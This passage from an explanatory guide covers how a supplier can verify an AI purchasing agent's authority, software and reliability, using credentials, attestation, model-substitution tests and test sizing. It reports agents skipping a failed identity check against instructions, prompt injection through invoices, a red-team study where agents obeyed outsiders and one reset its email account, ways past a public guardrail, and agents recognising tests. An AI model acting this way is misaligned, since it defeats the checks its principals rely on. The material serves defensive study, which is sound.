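1. Signature. It verifies the credential with Ana's public key. If someone has changed the limit from $1,000 to $2,000, this check fails.
2. Issuer. It confirms that the key belongs to Ana and that the company lets her authorise purchases. A fraudster who signs a credential with a key of his own would pass the first check but fail this one.
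3. Possession of the key. It sends the agent a new random number. The agent signs the number together with the order, and the software checks the result against the public key in the credential. Someone who copied only the credential can't do this, and a recording of an earlier answer won't match the new number.
4. Scope. It checks that the goods are office supplies and that the price is within the limit. With 20% tax, the order comes to $1,440, which is allowed. An $1,800 order would come to $2,160, so the supplier would have to refuse it.
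5. Expiry. It compares 30 November with its own clock, because a fraudster could put any date on the order.
6. Revocation. It looks for the credential on the company's list of withdrawn ones.

If all six checks succeed, the supplier has good evidence that the company allowed this agent to place orders of this size and hadn't withdrawn that permission when the checks ran.

Ordinary program code should make these checks, because language models are unreliable at them. In *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI models such as GPT-4.1 run a similar procedure more than 800 times. The models had tools for the cryptography but had to carry out the steps themselves. Some dropped or misspelled fields when copying a credential, which broke the signature. In one run, an agent failed to prove its identity, and the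 two agents agreed to go ahead anyway, against their instructions. Program code that requires the check would not skip it this way, though newer models might do better than the ones tested.

The six checks cover one order at a time. If a thief took control of the agent and sent a $2,000 order to each of 20 suppliers, every order would pass, and the total would be $40,000. Adding a monthly limit to the credential wouldn't help by itself, because each supplier sees only its own orders. Someone would have to track the total across all the suppliers.

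### Three ways to supply the evidence

The first way is to extend OAuth, a widely used protocol for giving one service limited access to another. South and colleagues give the example of a calendar service that reads a user's itinerary from an airline. The user logs in and approves access, and the calendar service receives a token to present to the airline. OAuth's designers wanted this access to continue while the user was offline, so OAuth suits a company whose staff are away.

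To use OAuth for agents, the company registers the agent with an identity provider that the supplier also trusts. Otherwise someone has to log in and authorise the agent at each supplier, which South and colleagues compare to setting up a new email program. They warn that a central provider can track an agent's dealings across many services.

OAuth token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standardised in 2020, lets an agent swap one token for another. The agent sends a server a token for the party it represents and can add a second token for itself. If the server's rules allow the exchange, the server returns a new token, which can name both parties and be limited to this supplier. If the agent passes the task to a second agent, another exchange can add that agent's name to the token. But the standard doesn't require each new token to carry fewer permissions than the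 last. It also treats the names of earlier agents as information only, so the supplier isn't supposed to use them to decide whether to grant access.

Sharif (2026) notes in *Agent Identity Framework*, an individual draft submitted to the IETF, that OAuth identifies only the registered program, though several agents may run inside it. If Ana's company runs its purchasing and travel agents in one program, withdrawing that program's access stops both.

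The second way combines decentralised identifiers with verifiable credentials. A decentralised identifier is a name that points to a public document containing its owner's public keys. The owner can replace the keys without asking a certificate authority. A verifiable credential is a signed claim about the holder of such an identifier. Ana's company would use its own identifier to sign a credential for the agent's identifier, and the agent would present it to the supplier. The supplier would then look up both sets of keys and make the same six checks.

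These credentials can keep some details private. In a design by the identity company Indicio, which Biometric Update describes, an agent could prove that it may spend enough to cover an order without revealing its full spending limit. But anyone can create an identifier, and the public document doesn't show who owns it, so the supplier must trust whoever vouches for the link between the identifier and the company. It must also trust the place that stores the keys, which in the prototype by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues was a shared ledger. They say there is still no settled way to decide which issuers deserve trust.

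The third way is to query an official register in real time. Finland's Suomi.fi e-Authorizations service lets online services check whether someone may act for another person or organisation. With a register like that, the supplier doesn't need to judge Ana's signature, and a withdrawal takes effect as soon as the company records it. But the Finnish service covers people and organisations, and the supplier would need a register that also covers an agent and a particular kind of purchase.

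| Method | What the parties need beforehand | What has to be online | Who could count total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth | An identity provider that the supplier trusts and that has registered the agent | The provider, when it issues a token | The provider, if every order needs a new token |
| Decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials | A trusted source of keys and a trusted issuer to vouch for the company | Only the revocation list, if the supplier already has the keys | Nobody, without a separate service |
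| Official register | A register that covers agents, an entry by the company, and access for the supplier | The register | The register, if suppliers report their orders |

For a first order, a register is the most convenient option if one exists, because the supplier needs no earlier arrangement with the company. If there is no register, the next best is a verifiable credential from an issuer the supplier already knows. OAuth makes more sense once the two companies trade regularly. South and colleagues expect combinations, such as an OAuth token that contains a verifiable credential, to be the most practical.

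### When the principal cannot be reached

Ana's leave doesn't end the agent's authority, because the company is the principal and she only signed on its behalf. If she signed the credential before her leave, the supplier can verify it without contacting her. But if the supplier relies on a login token to identify Ana, the provider has to keep confirming who she is after her login has lapsed, because these tokens often expire within hours.

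A credential's rules also may not cover every case. Suppose the agent is about to order six office chairs, and it isn't clear whether they count as office supplies. South and colleagues describe systems that ask the user whenever the rules neither allow nor forbid an act. While Ana is away, either someone else has to answer or the agent can't order the chairs. The company should choose between these options before she leaves and name a substitute who can both approve orders and withdraw the credential. Taking over the agent doesn't automatically make Ben that substitute.

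Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as launched in September 2025, lets buyers give permission in advance. A buyer who is present signs for the final basket, but one who will be away can instead sign an intent mandate. The mandate sets conditions, such as a maximum price and a deadline, and the agent may complete a purchase that meets them. For example, Ana might sign a mandate to buy 40 boxes of printer paper for no more than $1,500, including tax, by 20 November. The $1,440 order would meet those conditions.

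The mandate shows what Ana approved when she signed it, but she might not approve the same purchase now. If the price of paper halves the next week, the agent could still pay the old price without breaking her conditions. A mandate to charge a card also might not cover an order invoiced for payment after delivery, because the supplier needs the company's promise to pay.

In Indicio's design, the signing key stays on the person's own device, while the agent may run elsewhere. The agent asks the device for a mandate that ties together the amount, the seller and the transaction, so nobody can use it twice. Keeping the key on the device protects it, but requests wait if the device is offline, so an order that needs Ana's phone might be delayed until she returns. The company could avoid this delay by keeping a key on a server that signs within fixed rules. Indicio's plan is still largely untested.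 By September 2026, Indicio had shown an agent verifying a person's credential, but not agents delegating authority to one another at scale.

### Withdrawing permission when nobody answers

A thief who copies the agent's key on 3 November without anyone noticing can use it for almost four weeks if the credential expires on 30 November. The company can shorten that time by issuing credentials that last a day, but this only helps if the thief can't renew them as easily as the agent can.

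A better arrangement for Ana's leave is to let the permission lapse unless a person renews it. Ben, or whoever the company puts in charge, could renew it every Monday with a key that the agent can't use. If that person also becomes unavailable, the agent loses its authority within a week. The company's software can also revoke the credential when the agent places more than, say, five orders in a day. This may sometimes stop a legitimate order, but the company can issue a new credential the next morning.

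If the company's revocation list is offline, the supplier could refuse the order, accept it only if it is small, or accept it and hold the goods until the list is back online. Holding the goods causes little delay if they wouldn't leave the warehouse for two days anyway. Even when the list is online, the supplier should check it again just before shipping, because shipping is when the supplier takes the risk.

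If the company withdraws Ana's own power to authorise purchases, for example because she leaves for good, the credentials she signed might lapse at once or stay valid until they expire. The company should decide which in advance and publish the status of her authority as well as the agent's. A signature can still pass a mathematical check after a principal has died or lost legal capacity, whether or not the permission is still legally valid.

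### Passing permission on

The purchasing agent may delegate part of the job, such as finding the cheapest paper, to another agent. Each agent in a chain of delegations should give the next no more permissions than it has. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the OpenID Connect login standard, requires this and also requires the recipient to validate the whole chain. It recommends a time limit on every delegation.

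Say Ana's credential lets the purchasing agent buy office supplies, up to $2,000 per order, until 30 November. That agent gives a second agent permission to buy paper, up to $1,500 per order, until 14 November. The supplier applies the strictest terms in the chain, so it allows the $1,440 order for paper. If the second credential allowed $5,000 per order, the supplier should reject the chain, since the first agent couldn't grant more than $2,000.

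Narrowing each permission doesn't limit the total that agents can spend. If Ana had set an overall budget of $2,000, the first agent could give two others $1,500 each. Both permissions would be smaller than its own, but together the two agents could spend $3,000. To stay within the budget, the first agent would have to divide it, or all the agents would have to count their spending against one shared total.

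Permissions are also hard to narrow when agents pass them on in ordinary language. South and colleagues describe a project-management agent that requests financial data from an accounting agent. The accounting agent replies with an exact statement of the permissions it infers, such as reading two named columns of one dataset, and the user or the first agent approves that statement before any work starts. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying chains of several delegations. They judged that OAuth handles a single delegation well but not a longer chain.

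### Standards in late 2026

In February 2026, NIST published a concept paper for a project on agent identity, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, NIST asked how an agent can prove its authority to perform a specific action and how to handle delegation. NIST received around 650 emails in response, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. In that article, NIST's Ryan Galluzzo says more people want to adapt existing standards than want new ones.

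NIST has since published a summary of the comments, announced in its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term US agencies now have to use for AI.) In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles. They call for an agent to have its own identity and for its access to be minimal, temporary and revocable, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet all ten, and it plans demonstrations and a practice guide.

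Fifty-four governments back the ITU's group on trust and identity, but it is at an earlier stage. It can't issue binding standards and will pass its work to bodies that can. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that the IETF also held a session on delegation and traceability for agents at its San Francisco meeting.

In her assessment for the World Bank, Eichholtzer rated existing infrastructure as strong at authenticating the person who approves an action and partial at establishing whom an agent acts for. She described the ability to confirm that a specific action falls within the agent's authority as still "to be built". Her ratings are one specialist's judgement and concern government services. But this missing check matters most to a supplier, which needs to know whether the agent may place a particular order. A company and a supplier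 can build the check themselves, but the supplier can't expect a stranger's agent to arrive with a credential that the supplier's software can read.

### Valid orders that the company didn't want

A delegation credential, like a key certificate, can be valid even when the order is a mistake. For example, the agent may have read "40 boxes left" as "4 boxes left". The supplier might notice an unusual quantity, but it has no earlier orders to compare with this one.

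The agent may also follow someone else's instructions. An invoice it reads could contain hidden instructions to place an order, an attack known as prompt injection. In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had email, chat and control of a computer, for the study *Agents of Chaos* by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues. The agents sometimes obeyed people who weren't their owners. In one case, a researcher asked an agent to keep a secret and then delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so with her approval it reset its email account and lost access to its mail. The team had given the agents very broad permissions and hadn't followed the software's security advice. They wanted to show that such failures are possible, not to measure how common they are.

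An agent that follows an outsider's instructions still signs with its own key, so the possession check doesn't catch this. The limits on what the agent may do still apply if ordinary software enforces them. The outsider might then get the agent to order $2,000 of toner, but not to change the company's bank details.

Limits written in ordinary language are weaker. South and colleagues point out that people and programs can interpret a term like "sensitive data" differently in different contexts. "Order the usual supplies, nothing expensive" is ambiguous in the same way. They suggest that a language model turn such an instruction into exact rules, which the user then corrects and approves. Ana might find that "nothing expensive" has become a limit of $2,000 per order and lower it to $500. She might also miss an error, which is more likely when the rules are longer.

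Asking a person to approve every order isn't reliable either. According to @IT, NIST warns that people who get too many requests start to approve them without reading. Dominic Forrest of iProov, a company that sells face verification, also argues that a password or passkey alone doesn't show whether a human or the agent gave the approval.

NIST points instead to work on a "flight plan", in which a person approves a range of actions beforehand and a separate control stops the agent if it leaves that range. Ben would then have fewer requests to read and could give each one more attention. But he would rely on the software that enforces the plan, and Ana's signature doesn't show which software is running.

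## Checking which software is running

A tampered program can display the same version number as the original. Ben can detect tampering by hashing the agent's files and comparing the results with the hashes Ana wrote down before her leave. The supplier can't open those files, so it has to rely on what the computer running the agent reports, and whoever controls that computer can make it report anything.

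Remote attestation makes such an answer hard to fake by giving the supplier signed evidence, rooted in hardware, of which software is running. The hardware is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that other programs on the same machine, even the operating system, can't read or change. Phones use protected areas for biometric login, and cloud companies rent out servers that have them.

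### How attestation works

Suppose Ana's company runs the purchasing agent in a protected area on a rented server.

1. Someone the supplier trusts publishes a reference value, which is the measurement that the approved software should produce.
2. When the agent starts, the processor measures the software as it loads. The measurement is a hash.
3. The supplier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce.
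4. The hardware signs the measurement and the random number together, with a private key that never leaves the chip.
5. The supplier checks the signature with a certificate from the chip's maker. It also checks that the random number is the one it sent, as it did when the agent proved that it held its key.
6. It compares the measurement with the reference value.

One measurement can cover several parts. In a toy example, the code, the model and the instructions have the hashes 5, 8 and 12. Starting from 0, the processor multiplies the running value by 10, adds the next hash and keeps the remainder after dividing by 23. The running value becomes 5, then 12, then 17, which is the measurement. If someone swaps in a model with the hash 9, the values become 5, 13 and 4. The supplier sees 4 instead of 17 and knows that something has changed, but it can't tell which part unless the report also lists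 the hashes separately.

The six steps show that an approved copy of the agent is running somewhere, but not that it sent this order. A fraudster could pass the supplier's random number to a genuine machine and return that machine's answer. To prevent this, the software can create a new key pair inside the protected area, put the public key in the signed report, and sign the order with the private key. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) uses such a key in a design for public agencies that score grant applications with a language model.

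### Roles in the internet standard

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, names the roles in attestation and defines a vocabulary, but leaves the message formats to other documents. The IETF published it in 2023 as RFC 9334. Its status is informational, though people often call it the standard for attestation.

| Role | Task | Who has it here |
|---|---|---|
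| Attester | Produces the signed evidence | The server that runs the agent |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware | The chip's maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements of approved software | Ana's company, the software's publisher or a tester |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence and issues a result | A specialised service |
| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The supplier |

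The verifier and the relying party also each have an owner, who sets the rules they apply. In the six steps, the supplier acted as its own verifier, but few suppliers could do that in practice. According to the IETF working group's list, *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, it is unrealistic to expect every relying party to appraise such complex evidence.

Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to involve a separate verifier, neither of which requires Ana's involvement. In the passport model, the agent gets a result from the verifier in advance and shows it to each supplier. In the background-check model, the supplier forwards the agent's evidence to the verifier and waits for the result. The passport model still works if the verifier is offline when the order arrives, but the result may be out of date. A supplier therefore has good reason to wait for a fresh check on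 a first order from a stranger.

Attestation formats are only partly settled. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) lists a token format that became a proposed standard in 2025, and two formats for verifiers' results that were still drafts in May 2026. The format for reference values is also a draft. For now, the company and the supplier probably have to use the same verification service or agree on a format.

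### Proof-of-Guardrail

A developer may want to keep an agent's instructions secret and still prove that a filter checks what it does. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system for this. A guardrail is a filter that blocks tool calls or answers, either by fixed rules or because a model judges them unsafe. The system works as follows:

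1. The developer loads an open-source program, the wrapper, into a protected area. The wrapper contains the guardrail, and the hardware measures the two together.
2. The wrapper loads the private agent, which the hardware doesn't measure.
3. A user sends a message. The wrapper passes the agent's inputs and outputs through the guardrail, and its tool calls if there are any.
4. The wrapper hashes the message and the answer together, and the hardware signs this hash along with the measurement.
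5. The user works out the expected measurement from the published code, then checks the measurement, the hash and the signature.

Jin and colleagues tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's protected servers. To test the checks, they altered the guardrail's code 10 times, the signed document 100 times and the agent's answer 100 times. Verification correctly failed every time.

The protected agent took 25% to 38% longer to write its answers, and the guardrails took 28% to 30% longer to run. The paper gives the average slowdown as 34%, which is the average of the two measurements for the content-safety guardrail, but all four measurements average 30%. Signing added about a tenth of a second. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the price of the small one that would be enough without the protection, mainly because everything in the protected area has to fit in memory.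 Over 30 days, that is $138 instead of $7.50, which a company that places $1,200 orders could easily afford.

The proof establishes only a narrow claim, and Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise it as proof of safety. The content filter caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of its alarms were false. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can keep testing against it until something gets through. Nobody measures the agent, so a flaw in the wrapper might let the agent run commands inside the protected area and bypass the filter. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer load only text, such as instructions, and no programs.

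The technique looks more useful to the supplier if the guardrail is a simple rule. A filter that blocks any order above $2,000 only has to compare two numbers, so there is no model to fool. The supplier would then have evidence that the company's spending limit was in force when the agent placed the order.

### Code, weights, instructions and answers

Proof-of-Guardrail proves which filter ran, but it doesn't cover the rest of the configuration. Anyone who wants to check the model, the instructions or a particular answer needs a separate measurement for each.

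A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Proving which weights an agent uses requires running the model itself on protected hardware. Large models run on graphics processors, but the usual protected servers leave those processors' memory exposed. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, combined a protected AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip that has its own protection. Their system, Omega, hashes the agent's program, the model and any adapter (a small file that adjusts the model's weights), then combines the hashes into one identity for the agent. Starting a new protected machine took about 18 seconds, so Omega runs many agents on one machine and rehashes only what has changed.

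Instructions are easier to check, because they are short and a hash doesn't reveal them. Bicakci's design includes the agency's scoring rules in the measurement, so an auditor can confirm which rules the model used without applicants seeing them. The supplier could likewise confirm that the agent is using the instructions a tester read, without seeing them itself. If no outsider has read the instructions, a matching hash shows only that the company approved them.

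The measurement describes what the machine loaded, perhaps weeks ago, so it doesn't by itself prove that a given answer came from a given model. In Bicakci's design, software inside the protected area also hashes the exact input and output and signs both hashes before anything leaves. If the agent read a stock list and ordered 40 boxes, the signature would tie the order to that list and that model.

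An agent's tools need to be measured too. According to *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), an agent on attested hardware can still silently acquire new tools. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) also considers verified hardware insufficient and calls for evidence of what the agent can do.

The weights often can't be measured, because many agents send each request over the internet to a vendor's model, as the agent in the Proof-of-Guardrail experiment did with GPT-5.1. The measurement then covers only the program that sends the request. It can show that the program contacted the vendor's real server and which model it requested, but not which model the vendor ran. Microsoft offers a service that runs language models on protected hardware, but *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* says such hardware is unavailable in most current services that host models.

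### Checking a model that runs elsewhere

A vendor or reseller can save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model than the one the customer pays for. If the vendor doesn't offer attestation, the customer can look for a swap in other ways.

One way to check which model an agent used is replay, which means running the declared model again on the recorded inputs and comparing the outputs. This requires a copy of the model. Different outputs don't always mean the model was swapped, because a language model can give different answers to the same input.

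Cryptographic proofs avoid both problems. The vendor computes a short proof that this model produced this answer from this input, and anyone can check the proof without running the model. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the weights secret. But the vendor has to turn every calculation in the model into a form that the proof system can handle, which takes far more computation than producing the answer. Bicakci judges that this takes too much computation for models with tens of billions of weights, but he doesn't give a figure.

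*IMMACULATE* (2026) reduces the work by checking only a random sample of requests. Among the affected requests it checked, it detected a substituted model in more than 40% and a quantised model, which stores its weights less precisely to save money, in at least 1.3%. Even the lower rate is useful if the checks continue. If they are independent, about 230 checks of affected requests would give a 95% chance of catching a quantised model at least once, and six would be enough for a substituted one. The estimated false alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000 per request. The experiments produced no false alarms, but they covered only thousands of honest requests, too few to confirm that rate.

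Statistical tests can be run without the vendor's help. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed one for relays, which resell access to many companies' models. When asked to pick a random number from a list, a language model tends to favour certain numbers, and these numbers differ between models.

The test uses five questions of this kind. The tester puts each one 1,000 times to a trusted source of the real model and then 50 times to the relay. Suppose the real model answered 7 in 600 of 1,000 tries, while the relay returned 7 in 20 of 50. If the trusted source and the relay ran the same model, the best estimate of how often it answers 7 would be 620 in 1,050, or 59%, so about 30 of the relay's 50 answers should be 7. A chi-squared test squares each gap between an observed and an expected count, divides it by the expected count and adds up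 the results. Here the total is 7.9, and chance alone would give a total that large only about once in 200 tests. The method then combines the results for the five questions so that one strong mismatch can count even if the other four look normal.

Miao and colleagues tried this on 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. For the four whose costs they estimated, the reference answers cost a one-time 6 to 96 cents, and each later test cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents. For each of the four, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct. But that average covers 15 substitutes for every honest case, so an honest relay could fail up to 8% of its tests and the average could still be 99.5%. The test is set to raise a false alarm 5% of the time.

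A relay may also swap the model for only some requests. To detect this, *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) runs a separate copy of the claimed model and calculates how surprising each returned text would be if that model had written it. Honest services use different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is. Because a setting affects every answer, the method finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, then counts the answers that still look strange.

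The false alarm rate was never above 6.9% on 26 honest services that offered one of two open models. Mei and colleagues then simulated services that answered 10% of requests with a different model. With 200 requests, for less than 16 cents plus a few minutes on a graphics processor, they detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous version of the same model. In one set-up with long answers, they detected it at most 7% of the time, even when it wrote a quarter of the answers.

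| Method | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | A vendor that runs the model on protected hardware | Tampering by someone with physical access |
| Replay | A copy of the model and the recorded inputs | A substitute whose answers differ no more than the real model's own repeats |
| Cryptographic proof of every answer | A vendor willing to bear the computing cost | Hidden changes to the input before it reaches the model |
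| *IMMACULATE* | Proofs from the vendor for a sample of requests | A swap that affects very few requests |
| Miao and colleagues' test | A trusted source of the real model | A relay that recognises the test questions and sends them to the real model |
| Mei and colleagues' test | The claimed model's weights | A close relative of the claimed model |

Ben can use the number-picking test if the company has its own account with the model's vendor. If Ana had collected the 5,000 reference answers before her leave, he could repeat the test every week and notice many unannounced updates. At a 5% false alarm rate, he should expect two or three false alarms a year, so he should repeat the test before acting on any alarm. He couldn't identify the cause from a real mismatch, because hidden instructions or an added search tool can change the answers as much as a new model can. The supplier can't easily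 use any of these tests, because it deals with the finished agent and has no direct access to the model behind it.

### Agent Trust Infrastructure

A delegation credential identifies an agent by its key, and the key stays the same when someone replaces the model. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, propose a scheme that links an agent's key to the model it runs. Ana's company would run its own certificate authority and write the approved model, the tool list and a hash of the instructions into the agent's identity token. Every request would carry a signed report of what the agent is running now. The supplier would compare the report with the token and refuse the order if they differed.

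Nguyen and Husain evaluated the idea only in a simulation, which ran eight organisations inside a single program on one computer. Two of the organisations took part in the attack tests. The checks raised the share of attacks stopped from 0% to 100% when the attacker swapped the model, and from 27% to 100% when the attacker altered the instructions. The full set of checks added about 174 microseconds per request, and ordinary tasks succeeded about as often as before.

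The perfect scores mean less than they seem to. The simulation compared the running model with the approved one directly, so nobody could lie about which model was running. In real use, the report comes from the computer that hosts the agent, and a thief who controls that computer can send a false one. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge this and leave hardware attestation for later. The simulation also checked the agent that received a request, but the supplier needs to check the one that sent it. Their released software does check the sender, but their results don't come from it.

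### What protected hardware leaves open

Even with protected hardware, the measurement only describes the agent at launch. An agent with a memory changes every time it stores something new, so nobody can publish a reference value for its future memory in advance. The company could start the agent from the same approved memory for each order, but then the agent couldn't learn from previous orders. Otherwise, the relying party has to accept that part of the configuration is unverified. Birkholz and colleagues add that any part of a system may change just after it produces its evidence, so using a fresh random number reduces the risk of outdated evidence but doesn't eliminate it.

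Reference values also need a publisher that the relying party has reason to believe. A verifier can compute the measurement of open-source software from the published code, but for private software it has to trust a value that someone else supplies. Bicakci sees a conflict of interest when the organisation that runs a system also decides which version counts as approved, and would prefer an independent body to keep the list. He also proposes a public log of approved versions, so that nobody can quietly change the list after a dispute. The publisher has to keep updating the list because each security fix produces a new measurement, and it has to withdraw the old one if the flaw was serious.

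The method depends on the chip's maker. Anyone who stole the maker's signing keys or bypassed its protections could sign a report for software that never ran. Bicakci suggests using hardware from several makers when the stakes are high.

Physical access is another weakness. Birkholz and colleagues warn that someone who possesses a device can attack it in ways that others can't, and Bodea and colleagues exclude physical attacks from those Omega is meant to stop. Researchers have published such attacks on protected hardware, so a verifier shouldn't treat a valid signature as conclusive when the machine belongs to someone with a reason to cheat. A report from a server in the office of Ana's company is weaker evidence than the same report from a large cloud provider's data centre, but the chip maker's certificate shows only that the chip is genuine, not where it is. The supplier could accept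 reports only from machines that the cloud provider lists as its own, but it would then have to trust the provider's staff, which attestation is supposed to make unnecessary.

### What Ben and the supplier can conclude

Ben doesn't need special hardware if the company runs the agent on its own computer and he has no reason to suspect tampering. The hashes of the agent's files are enough. If an outside firm hosts the agent, he needs attestation. Either way, someone must have recorded the measurement while Ana was still using the agent. If the code, the instructions and the model all match, he can still use her record, apart from any changes in the agent's memory. If any of them differ, he has to test the agent again, even though the cause may be a harmless security fix.

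The supplier has no such record, so a match is most useful when a tester has published results for the same measurement. Without those results, the supplier learns only that the company is running the software it meant to run. The supplier still needs the delegation credential, because thousands of companies may run the same approved agent and only one will owe the $1,200.

Neither of them can tell from attestation whether the configuration behaves well. If the approved agent misreads one stock list in a hundred, an attested copy will do the same.

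## Testing the agent before relying on it

Suppose Ben wants a second agent to find the cheapest paper for the purchasing agent. An online directory lists five, and each maker says its agent compares prices accurately. A maker whose agent gets half of its comparisons wrong can say the same. Asking the agents how accurate they are doesn't help much either, because language models are poor at judging their own competence.

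*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) compares agent directories to the used-car market that economist George Akerlof described in 1970. Sellers know which cars are bad (the "lemons") but buyers don't, so buyers offer the price of an average car. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, and as they leave, the average car gets worse and the price falls. Two common protocols for connecting agents, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, let a maker list an agent's skills but have no field for how often the agent succeeds. A maker that pays for reliability therefore earns no more than one that only claims it, and has little reason to keep paying.

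The remedy is to make false claims expensive. Say a maker earns $500 from customers who think its agent is reliable and $200 from customers who don't, so a false claim gains it $300. If customers only read descriptions, every maker will claim its agent is reliable. Customers can instead demand a test that a bad agent's maker could pass only by spending more than $300 on cheating or repeated attempts. A false claim then loses money, while makers of good agents still take the test as long as it costs them less than $300. In the simplest version, where honest makers pass for free, Mittal writes the condition as c > g, where c is the cost of sustaining a false claim and g is the gain from making it.

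The paper is an analysis with no new measurements. In its simulation, false claims fell from a majority to almost none once c passed g, but Mittal chose all the reliability figures and no language model took part. The condition also can't hold where nobody can check the answers, or where a maker caught lying can return under a new name.

According to Mittal, screening adds at most one test task for each new pairing of agent and job, which seems too few. An agent that is right 90% of the time will usually pass a single task, so its maker has little reason to worry about being caught, but it would get 50 tasks in a row right only about 0.5% of the time.

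### A test in six steps

Ben can test the price-comparison agent on purchases his company has already made.

1. He defines failure before he starts. Here it means choosing the wrong goods, or an offer that costs more than the cheapest one after tax and delivery. He counts refusals separately, because an agent that admits it can't read a quotation does less harm than one that confidently names the wrong supplier.
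2. He draws the tasks from the intended use, with a random sample of last year's purchases. He tests rare but expensive kinds of purchase separately, for the same reason that he looked at Ana's foreign-currency invoices on their own.
3. He includes tasks with known answers. He works out the cheapest offer himself and stores the answers where the agent can't open them. Some offers should contain a trap, such as a low price that leaves out delivery.
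4. He fixes and records the configuration, and resets the memory after every task so that the agent can't learn from the test. If the agent runs on someone else's computer, he needs attestation to know that the tested configuration is the one he later uses.
5. He runs every task he planned and counts all the failures. If he rewrites an instruction to fix some of them, he needs new tasks, since the agent may now do well only on the old ones.
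6. He sets an expiry date. In an example by Mittal, an agent's listing gives a reliability of about 0.91, the test behind that figure, the input length beyond which accuracy falls, and the version tested. The claim is valid for 30 days, and a change of version ends it sooner.

### How many runs are enough

If an agent fails 1% of the time, its chance of completing n independent runs without failing is 0.99 to the power of n. After 299 runs, that chance is just under 5%. A test of 299 runs with no failures therefore supports a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence, by the same reasoning that gave the 3.1% bound on Ana's record. To support a rate below 0.1%, Ben needs 2,995 runs with no failures. He can estimate the number of runs needed by dividing 3 by the failure rate he wants to rule out.

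| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Ben has to choose the column in advance. If he plans 299 runs, sees one failure and then decides to continue to 473, he gives the agent a second chance. An agent that fails 1% of the time would pass under one rule or the other about 7.6% of the time, instead of 5%.

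Good agents often fail a test this strict. An agent that gets 1 task in 200 wrong has a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without an error. If an agent fails, Ben lacks the evidence to say its error rate is below 1%, but the failure alone doesn't show that the rate is above 1%.

The supplier can't run hundreds of tests on a stranger's purchasing agent. It could send a quotation with a deliberate mistake, such as 40 boxes at $30 each for a total of $1,500, and see whether the agent questions it. But even five such tests without a miss would rule out only failure rates above 45%. For stronger evidence, the supplier needs someone else's test results for the same configuration.

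### When test cases depend on each other

The calculation assumes that each run is an independent test. Suppose Ben's 300 test cases come from 30 suppliers, with 10 quotations in the same layout from each. If the agent either can or can't read a given layout, it will get all 10 quotations right or all 10 wrong. Ben has then run only about 30 independent tests, and a clean result supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 9.5%. Repeating one quotation 300 times would be worse, because it would show only how consistently the agent handles that quotation.

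Cases usually overlap only partly, so the evidence is worth between 30 and 300 tests. Ben learns more by adding a quotation from a new supplier than by adding another from an old one.

Ben also can't learn much about how the agent handles attacks from a random sample of ordinary purchases. Someone who hides instructions in a quotation can keep trying different wording until something works. Ben needs separate tests for attacks, and even if the agent passes them, he has checked only the attacks he thought of.

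### Errors across a chain of agents

Suppose the purchasing agent asks the price-comparison agent for the cheapest paper, and that agent asks a third to read the quotations. If each agent is right 85% of the time and their failures are independent, the final answer is right about 61% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). Mittal uses the same figures to show how quickly errors build up without any agent reporting a problem.

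Failures may not be independent, because agents often run on the same or similar models. The chain is right 85% of the time if all three agents fail on the same orders, but only 55% of the time if they always fail on different ones. If a check after each step caught half of the agent's errors and those errors were corrected, each step would be right 92.5% of the time and the chain about 79%, assuming independent failures. But a checking agent built on the same model may miss those errors.

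It is better for Ben to test the whole chain as one system. If he runs it 299 independent times, from the first request to the final answer, and sees no failures, that supports a failure rate below 1%, however the agents' errors are related. Testing the agents separately would take about 300 clean runs each, or 900 in all, to support the same total. It would also miss errors that arise only when one agent misreads another's correct answer. But the whole-chain result no longer applies once any agent changes, and Ben may not control all of them.

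### Agents that recognise a test

The main objection to testing is that an agent may behave differently when tested. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested "evaluation awareness".

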